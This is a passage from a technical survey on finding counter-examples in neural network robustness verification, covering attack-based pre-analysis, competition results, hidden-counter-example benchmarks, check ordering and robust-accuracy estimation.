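Many current verifiers begin with a gradient-based attack. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes PGD-style attacks as a common preliminary check before the proof, which takes more computation. The user has to choose the number of steps, the number of starting points and the loss to optimize.

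*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a program called FaVeX that divides this search into two stages. It first runs PGD with ten steps. If that fails, it runs 128 more searches in parallel on a graphics processor, with ten steps each. Some start at the lower and upper ends of the permitted intervals, and the rest at random points between them. Their loss is the smallest difference between the logits, which is much the same quantity that the greedy search of Feng and colleagues tries to reduce. The second stage takes about 1,280 gradient steps, far fewer than the 100,000 per image that the designers of the vision-transformer benchmark used to filter their inputs.

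Sampling is an even simpler way to search for a counter-example. The verifier in *PEREGRINN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) draws points uniformly from the permitted region and runs the network on them. If a point violates the property, it can stop without completing the proof.

Uniform sampling works much better on networks with few inputs than on those with many. Suppose the original class's lead is linear in the inputs, every coordinate influences it equally, and the nearest counter-example lies at half the radius. With five inputs, as in ACAS Xu, about one random point in 40 is a counter-example. With 784 inputs, as in MNIST, fewer than one in $10^{42}$ are. In a random point, the changes to individual coordinates largely cancel out, whereas an attack moves every coordinate in the direction that reduces the lead.

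SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, uses sampling only as a starting point. It draws a Sobol sequence, a set of points that covers the region more evenly than random ones. If none of them violates the property, the tool selects the regions with the most extreme outputs and searches those with black-box optimisation methods.

SobolBox also returns "unsat" when the output range it has found excludes a violation. This is not a proof, because the true range may be wider, and the tool's description calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of image-generating networks with five inputs, the organisers counted two incorrect results for SobolBox. These were probably false "unsat" answers, since it found ten counter-examples there and the leading tools found twelve.

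NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, begins with a "simulation-guided" search over a fixed number of samples. If the search finds no counter-example, NNV computes the set of possible outputs, first roughly and then more precisely. Its successor, n2v, searches with PGD instead. Another entrant, Agate, ran an attack and a proof method in parallel, so that the proof did not have to wait for the attack to fail. A late bug in how Agate recorded its counter-examples made them invalid, and the tool received 955 penalties.

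### Counter-examples in the 2026 competition

Konstantin Kaulen submitted SuperSimple to the 2026 competition as a deliberately minimal baseline, which lets us estimate how much a simple search can achieve. It runs PGD and then tries to prove the property with two versions of bound propagation, but it never branches. It ran without a graphics processor, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one.

In the competition's main track, SuperSimple found 1,007 counter-examples, 85% of the 1,182 found by the leader, α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple proved only 544 properties, 27% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982.

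The totals give only a rough idea of image robustness because 662 of SuperSimple's 1,007 counter-examples came from safeNLP, a benchmark of networks that classify sentences. Each safeNLP region is a box around several rewordings of the same sentence, with each rewording represented by 30 numbers. Without safeNLP, SuperSimple found 345 counter-examples and α,β-CROWN found 520, so SuperSimple's total falls to 66% of α,β-CROWN's.

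SuperSimple trailed the other tool by 175 counter-examples, 95 of which come from benchmarks on which SuperSimple produced no results. Another 45 come from SoundnessBench, whose counter-examples are designed to be hard for PGD to find. The other 35 are spread over benchmarks on which both tools produced results.

Four benchmarks test the robustness of image classifiers and have results for NNV, n2v, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN. The CORA benchmark uses images of handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10 objects. "Certified training" is the set of 60 checks described earlier, many of which timed out. The table shows how many counter-examples each tool found.

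| Benchmark | NNV | n2v | SuperSimple | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 10 | 35 | 35 | 38 |
| CORA | 104 | 126 | 126 | 127 |
| Certified training | 3 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 129 | 197 | 205 | 209 |

On these image benchmarks, SuperSimple found 98% as many counter-examples as α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple proved only 21 properties, all in CORA, while α,β-CROWN proved 318. For someone who needs only counter-examples, a PGD search would have done nearly as well as the best verifier.

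Results from the two Vanderbilt tools also suggest that PGD is better than sampling for images. NNV found 129 counter-examples and n2v found 197. This is not a controlled comparison, because the tools differ in other ways and NNV can also find counter-examples during its later analysis.

Sampling did better on ACAS Xu. This benchmark checks ten safety properties, most of which are not local robustness properties, over fairly large regions of a five-dimensional space. Three tools settled all 186 checks and found 47 counter-examples. SobolBox found 42 of them, while SuperSimple and n2v each found 38.

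The choice of search also mattered on SAT ReLU, a benchmark that encodes logical formulas as networks. Its counter-examples are isolated points whose coordinates are all zero or one. α,β-CROWN and n2v found all 50. SobolBox, which rounds its samples for such problems, found 49, and SuperSimple found 34. SuperSimple also gave 14 incorrect results on this benchmark, its only ones in the competition. A search designed around what the counter-examples are likely to look like can therefore do better than a standard attack.

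Two tools can find the same number of counter-examples on different inputs. On safeNLP, α,β-CROWN found counter-examples in 662 of the 1,080 checks and proved that the rest had none. SuperSimple also found 662, so they must be on the same inputs. On CIFAR-100, both tools found 33, but α,β-CROWN left 40 of the 200 checks unsolved, so the two sets could differ.

The competition tables count each counter-example once, whichever stage found it, so it is also unclear how much of α,β-CROWN's total came from an initial attack and how much from branch and bound. The tables cannot show how many counter-examples a verifier would miss without pre-analysis, or how much time the pre-analysis saved.

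### Filtered benchmarks

The success of a search also depends on how a benchmark's designers selected its inputs. The vision-transformer benchmark contains 200 checks on CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1/255. Its designers removed images that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts and images that a fast bounding method could easily prove robust. No tool found a counter-example in any of the remaining checks. This does not mean that attacks fail on vision transformers, because the designers had already removed the images on which PGD succeeded.

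In the CIFAR-100 set, by contrast, about 18% of the checks the designers kept had known counter-examples. That is around 36 of the 200 checks, close to the 33 counter-examples that several tools found. The designers' selection therefore largely fixed the share of SAT answers before the competition started, so that share is little evidence of how many counter-examples PGD misses.

A third benchmark, ml4acopf, concerns networks that predict solutions for power grids. Its designers adjusted the perturbation size and permitted error by testing whether a simple PGD attack could easily find a violation. SuperSimple found no counter-examples, while α,β-CROWN found six. NNV, n2v and SobolBox each found three, so resistance to one attack does not imply resistance to other searches that use little computation.

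Removing easy counter-examples also makes it harder to detect false proofs. On the vision-transformer benchmark, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 checks, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The organisers accepted ACT's results because nobody had a counter-example to them. The results may be correct, but the benchmark provides no way to confirm them, and ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues recall a similar case from 2023, when the verifier Marabou reported proofs for an entire vision-transformer benchmark. Those proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

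### Counter-examples hidden from attacks

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on problems with known answers. They trained its networks to contain counter-examples that attacks fail to find, so the benchmark also shows that a pre-analysis can miss counter-examples. They used small networks with 10 to 75 inputs and two classes, and generated the initial inputs at random. For each of 26 networks, they chose ten initial inputs that should have a hidden counter-example and ten that should not.

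Zhou and colleagues placed each planned counter-example near a corner of the ball, moving every coordinate by at least 98% of the radius. They then trained the network toward two conflicting aims, misclassifying the planned point and correctly classifying the other points in the ball. A standard loss made the wrong class win by a wide margin, which made the counter-example easier for attacks to find, so they used a loss that stops rewarding a larger margin once it reaches 0.01.

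For the second aim, they attacked the network with PGD throughout training and trained it to resist the points the attack found. Training only on the newest points tended to undo earlier progress, so they kept each input's points from the last 300 rounds. After training, they attacked each ball with AutoAttack and with PGD (1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps). Of the 260 planned counter-examples, 206 survived these tests.

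These counter-examples lie very close to points the network classifies correctly. On two networks, with radii of 0.5 and 0.2, Zhou and colleagues estimated the average distance to the nearest such point at 0.00026 and 0.00073, respectively. They suggest that this closeness makes the counter-examples hard to find. Training also made the network resistant to the kind of attack a pre-analysis typically uses.

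Zhou and colleagues then gave four verifiers, some in several versions, 100 seconds per check. On most of the networks, the verifiers found few or none of the hidden counter-examples. The highest reported rate was 65%, by a version of α,β-CROWN on networks with a sigmoid activation. That figure averages the rates from two settings, one with ten counter-examples and the other with one, and corresponds to finding four of the eleven. The verifiers' own search and branching therefore did not reliably make up for the failed attacks within the time limit.

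Most of the remaining checks ended without an answer, but some ended in false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both wrongly reported that certain networks with average-pooling layers were robust. These layers replace small patches of an image with their average. The error came from a software library that both verifiers use, which was written as if the distance between patches always equals their width. Its developers corrected the error after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou also gave false proofs for some networks, and the cause remains unknown. No attack had exposed these errors because the benchmark contained only counter-examples that the attacks had missed.

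SoundnessBench later became part of the yearly competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every check in that year's set had a counter-example, so an UNSAT answer probably indicated a bug. The 2026 set of 60 checks also included properties that verifiers could prove. α,β-CROWN proved 14 properties and found 45 counter-examples, with one incorrect result. The runner-up, Vibecheck, proved 14 and found 39. SuperSimple proved 11 but found no counter-examples.

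SuperSimple's failed searches therefore gave no useful indication of whether an input was robust. However, n2v, which also uses PGD, found 14 counter-examples on the same benchmark, so an attack's settings, or the other methods a tool combines it with, can evidently affect how many counter-examples the tool finds. The result for α,β-CROWN also needs some caution, because its developers proposed the benchmark and knew how it was built.

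Hidden counter-examples show that PGD can fail, but not how often it fails on networks that nobody has designed to resist attacks. The four image benchmarks suggest that such failures are uncommon, since SuperSimple found only four fewer counter-examples than α,β-CROWN, out of 209. Four is a lower limit on the number PGD missed, because α,β-CROWN left 113 of the 640 checks in these benchmarks unsolved, and some of them may contain counter-examples that neither tool found.

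### Searching during the proof

A verifier can also keep looking for counter-examples after it has started the proof. Wu and colleagues do this with a method called DeepSoI, which works on the relaxed problem that the verifier uses for its bounds. A solution to that problem may give a ReLU node an output $a$ that does not match its incoming sum $z$. DeepSoI measures the total mismatch as

$$\sum_{\text{ReLU nodes}}\min(a-z,\;a).$$

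The relaxed problem guarantees $a\ge0$ and $a\ge z$, so each term is non-negative, and it is zero exactly when $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. If the total is zero, the solution corresponds to a real run of the network and is a counter-example. DeepSoI assumes a state, active or inactive, for each node, minimises the resulting linear function, and then changes the assumption for one random node. It always accepts a change that reduces the mismatch and sometimes accepts one that does not, which helps it escape local minima. If it finds no counter-example after a few rejected changes, the verifier branches and repeats the search in the smaller parts. With the same branching rule, DeepSoI raised the number of solved checks from 463 to 711 out of 990. In a separate test on 120 MNIST checks, Wu and colleagues started from the smallest perturbation AutoAttack found and looked for a smaller one. They found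 one in 53.3% of cases, with an average reduction of 26.3%. At a radius between the two perturbation sizes, AutoAttack could have missed a counter-example inside the ball if used as a pre-analysis.

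## How ordering and early search save time

Starting with inputs that are likely to have counter-examples saves time in two ways. The user needs fewer checks, and each check is shorter on average because SAT answers usually come sooner than UNSAT answers. A simple model of running time separates these effects, gives the best order for the checks, and shows when a search before verification saves more time than it takes.

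### The order that finds a counter-example soonest

Suppose input $i$ has a counter-example with probability $p_i$ and takes $c_i$ seconds to check on average. Suppose also that every check reaches an answer, and that the result for one input carries no information about the others. The user works through a list and stops at the first counter-example. Each check takes place only if all earlier ones have failed, so the expected time is

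$$T=c_1+(1-p_1)\,c_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\,c_3+\dots$$

Now swap two neighbours $a$ and $b$. This does not affect the inputs before them. It does not affect those after them either, because the user gets that far only if both fail, which has probability $(1-p_a)(1-p_b)$ in either order. Once the user reaches the pair, the expected time for it is $c_a+(1-p_a)c_b$ with $a$ first and $c_b+(1-p_b)c_a$ with $b$ first. The first expression minus the second is

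$$p_b\,c_a-p_a\,c_b,$$

which is negative exactly when $p_a/c_a>p_b/c_b$. Any list that is not in decreasing order of $p/c$ contains a neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair shortens the expected time. Repeated swaps eventually sort the list, so decreasing $p/c$ is the best order.

Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane studied this kind of search in 1975, with the example of digging for treasure at several sites. Geiger and Barnett, in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* (1991), retell the example and prove the rule with the same swap. Kadane and Simon, in *Optimal Detection Search* (1975), let a successful search cost a different amount from a failed one, which suits verification. If a SAT answer takes $t_S$ seconds and an UNSAT answer $t_U$, then

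$$c=p\,t_S+(1-p)\,t_U.$$

### A worked example

Suppose a SAT answer takes 60 seconds and an UNSAT answer takes 1,200. An input with probability $p=0.9$ of a SAT answer then takes $0.9\cdot60+0.1\cdot1{,}200=174$ seconds on average, and one with $p=0.2$ takes 972. Checking inputs with $p=0.9$ therefore yields a counter-example every 193 seconds on average, compared with every 4,860 seconds for inputs with $p=0.2$. This is about 25 times as fast, with a factor of 4.5 due to the higher probability and 5.6 due to shorter checks.

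With just these two inputs, starting with the likelier one takes $174+0.1\cdot972=271$ seconds on average. The opposite order takes 1,111.

The average time per counter-example can also be written as

$$\frac{c}{p}=t_S+\frac{1-p}{p}\,t_U.$$

If $t_S$ and $t_U$ are the same for all inputs, this falls as $p$ rises, so sorting by $p$ alone gives the best order. A user can then sort by decision margin without estimating running time, as long as smaller margins mean higher probabilities.

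### Where a twelvefold speed-up came from

Feng and colleagues recorded how many checks and how much total time Reluplex needed to find 50 counter-examples. For the first ACAS Xu network at a radius of 0.01, the speed-up splits into two factors.

| | Random inputs | Small-margin inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 348 | 58 | 6.0 |
| Minutes per check | 6.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Total minutes | 2,374.67 | 196.33 | 12.1 |

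Most of the gain came from needing fewer checks. At a radius of 0.1 on the same network, faster checks contributed more, with 1.9 times fewer checks and 2.7 times less time per check. Random inputs succeeded nearly half the time at that radius, but the failures took much longer.

The model also gives rough estimates of the two running times at the smaller radius. About 14% of the random checks and 86% of the small-margin checks ended in SAT. If the time depends only on the verdict, the averages of 6.8 minutes for random checks and 3.4 minutes for small-margin checks imply about 2.7 minutes for a SAT answer and 7.5 minutes for any other outcome, including time-outs. This does not test the model, because two unknown times can always be chosen to match two averages. Reluplex may also have found counter-examples faster around small-margin inputs, but these totals cannot show whether it did.

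### When an early search pays

Let a pre-analysis take $s$ seconds and succeed with probability $g$, and let $v$ be the time the verifier would have needed on the inputs where the search succeeds. The average check then takes $c+s-gv$ seconds instead of $c$, so the search pays if

$$s<g\,v.$$

The search can succeed only on inputs that have a counter-example, so $v$ is the time for a SAT answer, which is much shorter than the time for an UNSAT answer.

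In the worked example, suppose a search takes 10 seconds and finds half of all counter-examples. For the input with $p=0.9$, $g$ is 0.45, so the search saves an average of $0.45\cdot60=27$ seconds. After subtracting the 10 seconds spent searching, the average check falls from 174 to 157 seconds. For the input with $p=0.2$, the search saves only 6 seconds, so the average check grows from 972 to 976 seconds. Even when a quick search takes more time than it saves, it adds very little relative to the length of the check.

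This explains why the greedy search of Feng and colleagues added little on random inputs and much on chosen ones. In the runs described above, the search found 22 of the 50 counter-examples in both cases. At 2.7 minutes each, that saves about an hour of verifier time, which is about 3% of the total for random inputs and 31% for small-margin inputs. The measured saving with small-margin inputs was 80 minutes. With random inputs, chance differences between batches hide such a small effect. Adding the search shortened the total on this network but lengthened it on the third network at the same radius.

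The condition changes if the verifier would have run out of time on some inputs where the search succeeds. The search then also produces counter-examples that the user would otherwise have missed. If it raises the share of checks that end in SAT from $p$ to $p+\Delta$, it increases the number of counter-examples per second whenever

$$s<g\,v+\Delta\,\frac{c}{p}.$$

Each extra counter-example saves $c/p$, the average time needed to find one without the search. This term can be large when time-outs are common, as they probably were on the second ACAS Xu network at a radius of 0.1.

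Both conditions assume that the verifier checks each input right after the search around it, but searching around all inputs first can be faster. In the worked example, the search around the less promising input has a 10% chance of finding a counter-example in 10 seconds, or 1% per second. Verifying the more promising input after a failed search has only about a 0.3% chance per second. Searching around both inputs before verifying either therefore lowers the expected time to the first counter-example from 255 to 244 seconds. The gain grows with the number of inputs. This is consistent with the result of Suya and colleagues, who saved most of their queries by trying a short attack on every image first.

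### Estimating how long a check will take

Running times also differ between inputs with the same verdict, so sorting by probability alone can give the wrong order. Suppose one input has $p=0.5$ and takes 2,100 seconds on average, while another has $p=0.2$ and takes 50 seconds. Starting with the second takes 1,730 seconds on average, compared with 2,125 for starting with the first.

The size of a network is a poor guide to running time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares MNIST networks at a radius of 0.1. Two of them have the same design and 4,804 ReLU nodes each, but the average check took 3.5 seconds on one and 136 seconds on the other. On the slower network, the bounds did not settle whether 546 of the nodes were active or inactive, compared with 121 on the faster one. A network with ten times as many nodes, 312 of them undecided,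 took 46 seconds. Checks also tended to be faster on networks where the bounds ruled out more rival classes in advance. These figures are averages for each network, but a user can count the undecided nodes and ruled-out classes for each input.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, combine five such measures in a "Difficulty Profile":

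- the smallest margin at sampled points in the ball
- the looseness of simple interval bounds
- the share of undecided nodes
- the variety of slopes at the sampled points
- the number of input coordinates that noticeably affect the margin

Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers on 225 checks they had constructed to be robust, and on two existing benchmarks. The measures interact. For example, the share of undecided nodes had little effect on time-outs when only a few coordinates affected the margin. They do not claim that the profile alone predicts running time.

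Starting with small margins may put some of the slowest UNSAT checks near the front, because an input that lies near a boundary but is still robust at the chosen radius can be especially hard to verify. For one group of 31 checks, Troxell and colleagues computed each input's exact distance to the boundary and set the radius just below it. Each of the five verifiers solved between 19 and 27 of these checks within ten minutes. In the worked example, however, an UNSAT answer for the input with $p=0.9$ would have to take 12 hours instead of 20 minutes before the input with $p=0.2$ became the better choice.

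Any estimate also has to be specific to the verifier being used, because tools can take very different amounts of time on the same check. Ladner and colleagues list one vision-transformer check that three tools reported as UNSAT after about 1, 27 and 54 seconds.

### Stopping hopeless checks

A user can also stop any check that takes too long. In the worked example, every SAT answer takes 60 seconds, so stopping all checks at that point loses no counter-examples. The time per counter-example falls from 193 to 67 seconds for inputs with $p=0.9$, and from 4,860 to 300 seconds for inputs with $p=0.2$. Early stopping reduces the advantage of the better inputs from 25-fold to 4.5-fold, which is the ratio of the two probabilities. Real SAT times vary, so a fixed cut-off would lose some counter-examples.

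The stopping method of Kaulen and colleagues, described earlier, adapts to each check. It uses a separate classifier for each ten-second mark. The classifiers use both fixed features, such as the decision margin, and measures of progress, such as the current bounds, the depth of the search tree and the share of branches that the verifier has cleared. Among checks that ran beyond ten seconds, the classifiers on average identified 84% of the time-outs and wrongly stopped 5% of the checks that the verifier would have solved.

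The method was less reliable with few training examples. On one MNIST network, α,β-CROWN failed to solve only 11 of 929 checks, and the classifiers recognised just 43% of the time-outs. On another benchmark, the classifiers stopped 53% of the checks that VeriNet would have needed more than ten seconds to solve. This lost only 8 of 176 solved checks, because VeriNet solved most of them within ten seconds.

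The reported saving in running time does not include the time spent training the classifiers. Kaulen and colleagues ran every check to its end or to the time limit, then simulated early stopping on the recorded data. They trained separate classifiers for each benchmark and verifier. Someone with a new network would need similar training runs, so the method makes most sense when many more checks will follow.

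Kaulen and colleagues count an UNSAT answer as a success and stop only checks that they expect to time out. Someone looking only for counter-examples does better to stop a check once the next input offers a higher chance of SAT per second. Suppose a check has a 10% chance of ending in SAT and will take another 500 seconds on average. Its chance of SAT is 0.0002 per second, compared with 0.005 for a new input with $p=0.9$ in the worked example. Switching to the new input is therefore better, even though the current check might still succeed.

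### Where the model breaks down

Nobody knows $p$ in advance. The margin gives a ranking but not a probability, and the ranking may be poor on a particular network. This makes the results depend on each other, because a run of UNSAT answers for the inputs with the smallest margins suggests that the margin ranks inputs poorly on this network. The user should therefore revise the order as results come in. The user could also occasionally check an input with a larger margin, much as Zhang and colleagues mix in less suspicious branches, although they did not test this for initial inputs.

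Similar inputs cause another kind of dependence. Suppose two nearly identical images each have $p=0.5$ and always get the same verdict, while a third, unrelated image has $p=0.4$. If all checks take equally long, the rule puts the two similar images first, and the search takes 2 checks on average. Checking the unrelated image second reduces the average to 1.8, because if the first image has no counter-example, its near-copy won't have one either.

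Earlier checks can also change how long later ones take. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) reuse information from previous solutions when the input, the radius or the network changes. This reduced running time in most cases and solved some checks that had timed out when run from scratch. With such a verifier, $c$ depends on the previous check, so swapping two adjacent inputs can also change how long the next input takes to check.

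If the verifier has a time limit, $p$ must be the probability that it finds a counter-example within that limit, rather than the probability that one exists. A deadline for the whole search can also reverse the best order. For example, with 1,000 seconds left, one input might have $p=0.9$ and take 900 seconds, while another has $p=0.2$ and takes 150. Trying the second input first, as the $p/c$ rule prescribes, leaves too little time for the first, so the chance of success is 20% instead of 90%.

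When several machines share the list, they may check neighbouring inputs at the same time, so the swapping argument no longer applies. The order still largely determines when the first counter-example appears if there are thousands of inputs and a few machines, but it makes no difference if there are as many machines as inputs. It also doesn't change the total work if the user has to check every input, for example to measure robust accuracy.

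Fast verifiers shrink the gap between SAT and UNSAT times. On the CORA image benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN typically took about 6.3 seconds for a SAT answer, and some UNSAT answers took 7.9 seconds. Much of that time was probably spent starting up. If the worked example used these times, the input with $p=0.9$ would yield only 5.3 times as many counter-examples per second as the one with $p=0.2$, instead of 25 times. However, α,β-CROWN left 27 of the 180 checks on this benchmark unsolved. When most answers take only seconds, ordering saves time mainly by postponing the checks that would time out.

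## What the counter-examples found first can show

Feng and colleagues measure success by how many counter-examples a method finds in 24 hours, or by how long it takes to find 50. Most users want counter-examples for a further purpose, such as refuting a claim, retraining a network, comparing networks or estimating robust accuracy. Inputs with small margins suit some of these purposes much better than others.

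### Refuting a robustness claim

A single counter-example refutes the claim that a network is locally robust at every input in a given set, however the tester chose the input. Starting with the inputs that have the smallest margins therefore has no drawback. More counter-examples add nothing to the refutation, so the time to the first one matters more than the number found in a day.

A claim about a percentage takes more work to refute. If a developer states that a network has a robust accuracy of at least 95% on 10,000 test images, a tester has to find 501 images that the network misclassifies or that have a counter-example nearby. Margin order still shortens the search, but ten counter-examples around the same image count only once, and one around a randomly generated input does not count at all because the claim covers only the test images.

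### Collecting inputs for retraining

Feng and colleagues mention retraining on adversarial examples as a common way to make networks more robust, but they did not retrain a network on the counter-examples they found. Their experiments show that margin order yields counter-examples faster, but not whether retraining on them makes a network more robust.

Counter-examples collected in margin order may lack variety. Ngnawé and colleagues note that robustly trained networks are often more fragile on some classes than on others. On a strongly margin-consistent network, where margin and boundary distance rank inputs in nearly the same order, the margins reflect these differences, so a list sorted by margin starts with many images from the weakest classes. That helps if the aim is to strengthen those classes, but the other classes may hardly appear among the first few hundred examples. On a weakly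 margin-consistent network, the correlation between margin and boundary distance varied considerably between classes, so sorting by margin could miss a fragile class.

Adversarial training can also train the network on wrong labels, because it usually gives a perturbed image the class of the original. If the original is a 0 that almost looks like a 6, the perturbation may turn it into a real 6, which the network then learns to classify as a 0.

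### Comparing networks

The success rate on small-margin inputs is a poor measure of how fragile a network is, as Feng and colleagues' 24-hour experiments on three ACAS Xu networks illustrate. The table shows the share of checks that ended in SAT at a radius of 0.01.

| ACAS Xu network | Random inputs | Small-margin inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7% | 88.6% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 16.9% | 96.9% |

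Network 2 is by far the least fragile when judged by the random inputs, but it is worse than network 1 when judged by the small-margin inputs. Time-outs affect both columns, but a simpler reason for the reversal is that the small-margin column mostly measures how well the margin identifies inputs near a decision boundary, which every network that predicts more than one class has. It does not measure how much of the input space lies close to that boundary.

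Even a fair sample of inputs can mislead when the goal is to compare training methods rather than two particular networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. All ten had an accuracy of about 99.5%. At a radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for an average of 54.3% of the first 100 test images, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 percentage points. The largest improvement in the 11 robust training papers they surveyed was 9.85 points, and none of those papers reported confidence intervals.

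Le and Cao also compared the results on the first 50 images with those on the other 50. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97 at every radius, so the same networks did well on both halves. For networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. These networks differed less from one another, so chance probably affected their ranking more. A ranking that can change between two ordinary halves of a test set may change even more between the smallest-margin inputs and the rest.

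### Estimating robust accuracy

Selection bias is most harmful when the user wants to estimate a quantity such as robust accuracy. Suppose a test set consists of 1,000 correctly classified inputs, 400 of which are non-robust at the chosen radius, so robust accuracy is 60%. A user verifies the 100 inputs with the smallest margins, finds counter-examples for 90 and proves the other 10 robust. Estimating robust accuracy from these results would give 10%, far below the true 60%, because the user deliberately picked inputs that were likely to fail.

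The 100 checks prove only that robust accuracy is between 1% and 91%, because at least 10 of the 1,000 inputs are robust and at least 90 are not.

With 100 randomly chosen inputs, the user would find about 40 counter-examples, and the estimate would fall within about nine percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time. A user who has already checked the small-margin inputs can keep those results and add a random sample of the other 900. If 34 of 100 sampled inputs are non-robust, this suggests about 306 among the 900. Adding the 90 known cases gives 396 non-robust inputs, for an estimated robust accuracy of 60.4%.

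### Binary search over the sorted inputs

If the network is perfectly margin-consistent, margin order makes estimation much easier. The 400 non-robust inputs then occupy the first 400 places in the sorted list, and the user only has to find where they end. The search starts in the middle of the list. An UNSAT answer at position 500 means that all later inputs are robust too, and a SAT answer at position 250 means that all earlier ones are non-robust. Each check halves the range:

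| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 500 | 250 | 375 | 437 | 406 | 390 | 398 | 402 | 400 | 401 |
| Answer | UNSAT | SAT | SAT | UNSAT | UNSAT | SAT | SAT | UNSAT | SAT | UNSAT |

After ten checks, the user knows that exactly 400 inputs are non-robust. Only five of those checks produced a counter-example, so the best strategy for estimating how many inputs are non-robust is not the best one for collecting counter-examples.

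Real networks are only approximately margin-consistent, and exceptions can cause errors in binary search. If the input at position 500 happened to have a counter-example, the search would never check earlier positions again and would report at least 500 non-robust inputs. The last few checks are also likely to be slow, because the boundary distances of those inputs are very close to the radius. A time-out would not show which half to search next, although the user could try a neighbouring input instead.

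### Estimating from a random subset

Ngnawé and colleagues propose a method that tolerates exceptions better. It works as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the test set, for example 500 of 10,000 images.
2. Estimate the boundary distance of each image in the subset with an attack, and note which images are non-robust at the chosen radius.
3. Find the margin threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy of the subset.
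4. Apply the threshold to the whole test set, and count the images that the network classifies correctly with a margin above it.

The last step requires one run of the network per image and no further attacks. For most of the 32 CIFAR networks, the average error was below two percentage points when the subset had 300 or more images. The estimates were inaccurate for DI0 and XU80, the two networks with weak margin consistency.

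The subset is chosen at random, not by small margin, so the method avoids the bias in the worked example. Random choice may also account for much of the method's accuracy. If the true figure is near 50%, counting the robust images among 300 random ones would give an average error of about 2.3 percentage points. Counting would also work on DI0 and XU80, since it doesn't use the margin. The threshold is therefore worth the extra step only if it is more accurate than a plain count on the network in question. Both methods tend to overestimate robust accuracy when they rely on attacks, because attacks can miss counter-examples.

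### Robust on the hardest inputs

König gives a different reason for starting with small margins. If a network is robust on the inputs where it is most likely to fail, one can "at least heuristically assume" that it is also robust on the rest. With perfect margin consistency, this assumption would be unnecessary, because an UNSAT answer for the input with the smallest margin would prove that the network is robust on all the others.

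Without margin consistency, we can't conclude anything from such results. In the two-neuron example, the input with the smaller margin was robust and the other was not. A random sample gives better grounds for confidence. If 13 of 100 inputs were non-robust, 20 random checks would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. We can't calculate a similar probability for the 20 inputs with the smallest margins, because the result depends on how well the margin predicts robustness on that network.

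König's racing method relies only partly on this assumption, since it still verifies the surviving networks on every image. The risk is that it eliminates the wrong network. Suppose network A has 10 non-robust images out of 100, all at the front of its sorted list, while network B has 30 spread evenly through its list. A fails on its first image, while B probably passes and gets a point. That eliminates A, although it is robust on 90 images and B on only 70. Sorting can therefore favour a network whose margins are uninformative. This did not happen in König's experiments, but networks can differ widely in margin consistency. König leaves the precise relationship between margin and boundary distance to future work.

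### Ambiguous and unrealistic inputs

A counter-example can be formally valid and still be of little interest. For example, Feng and colleagues found barely legible digits at the smallest margins, and switching from 4 to 9 on a digit that could be either is hardly a mistake. Counter-examples found from randomly generated inputs may also be of little interest, because such inputs may never occur in use and random noise has no correct label for a network trained only on digits.

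In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) propose a way to separate genuine counter-examples from those in which the new class is visually justifiable. They assume an oracle $O$, such as a human expert, that assigns every image $x$ a set $O(x)$ of one or more acceptable labels. A counter-example $x'$ is a false positive if the network's label $C(x')$ is in $O(x')$, and a true positive otherwise. For example, if a perturbed 0 looks like either a 0 or a 6 and the network classifies it as 6, the counter-example is a false positive. A perturbed 1 that still looks only like a 1 but is classified as 3 is a true positive.

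Because experts cannot label thousands of images, Afzal and colleagues use an ensemble of other classifiers instead. A label counts as acceptable if at least 3 of 9 networks choose it on MNIST, or at least 4 of 13 on CIFAR-10. They ran α,β-CROWN on three networks per dataset, with 1,000 randomly selected images each. They report false-positive rates of 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, but each rate matches the results for only one network and radius. The rates calculated from the published counts for all networks and radii are 5.7% and 3.4%.

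A manual check of the counter-examples for one network per dataset revealed more false positives. On MNIST, 79 of 695 counter-examples (11.4%) had a justifiable class, and the ensemble had detected only 35 of those 79. On CIFAR-10, 35 of 615 (5.7%) did, and the ensemble had detected 8 of those 35. The ensemble therefore missed more than half of these false positives on each dataset. Afzal and colleagues selected images at random, so the share of false positives is probably higher among images with the smallest margins, but they did not measure this.

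They also changed the property itself. Let $E(x_0)$ be the set of labels that the ensemble accepts for the initial input. The network is ensemble-guided locally robust at $x_0$ if

$$C(x)\in E(x_0)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|\le\delta.$$

The verifier now looks for a point where some class outside $E(x_0)$ scores at least as high as every class inside it. This definition applies the initial input's labels to the whole ball, so a perturbed image that resembles a new class can still count as a counter-example.

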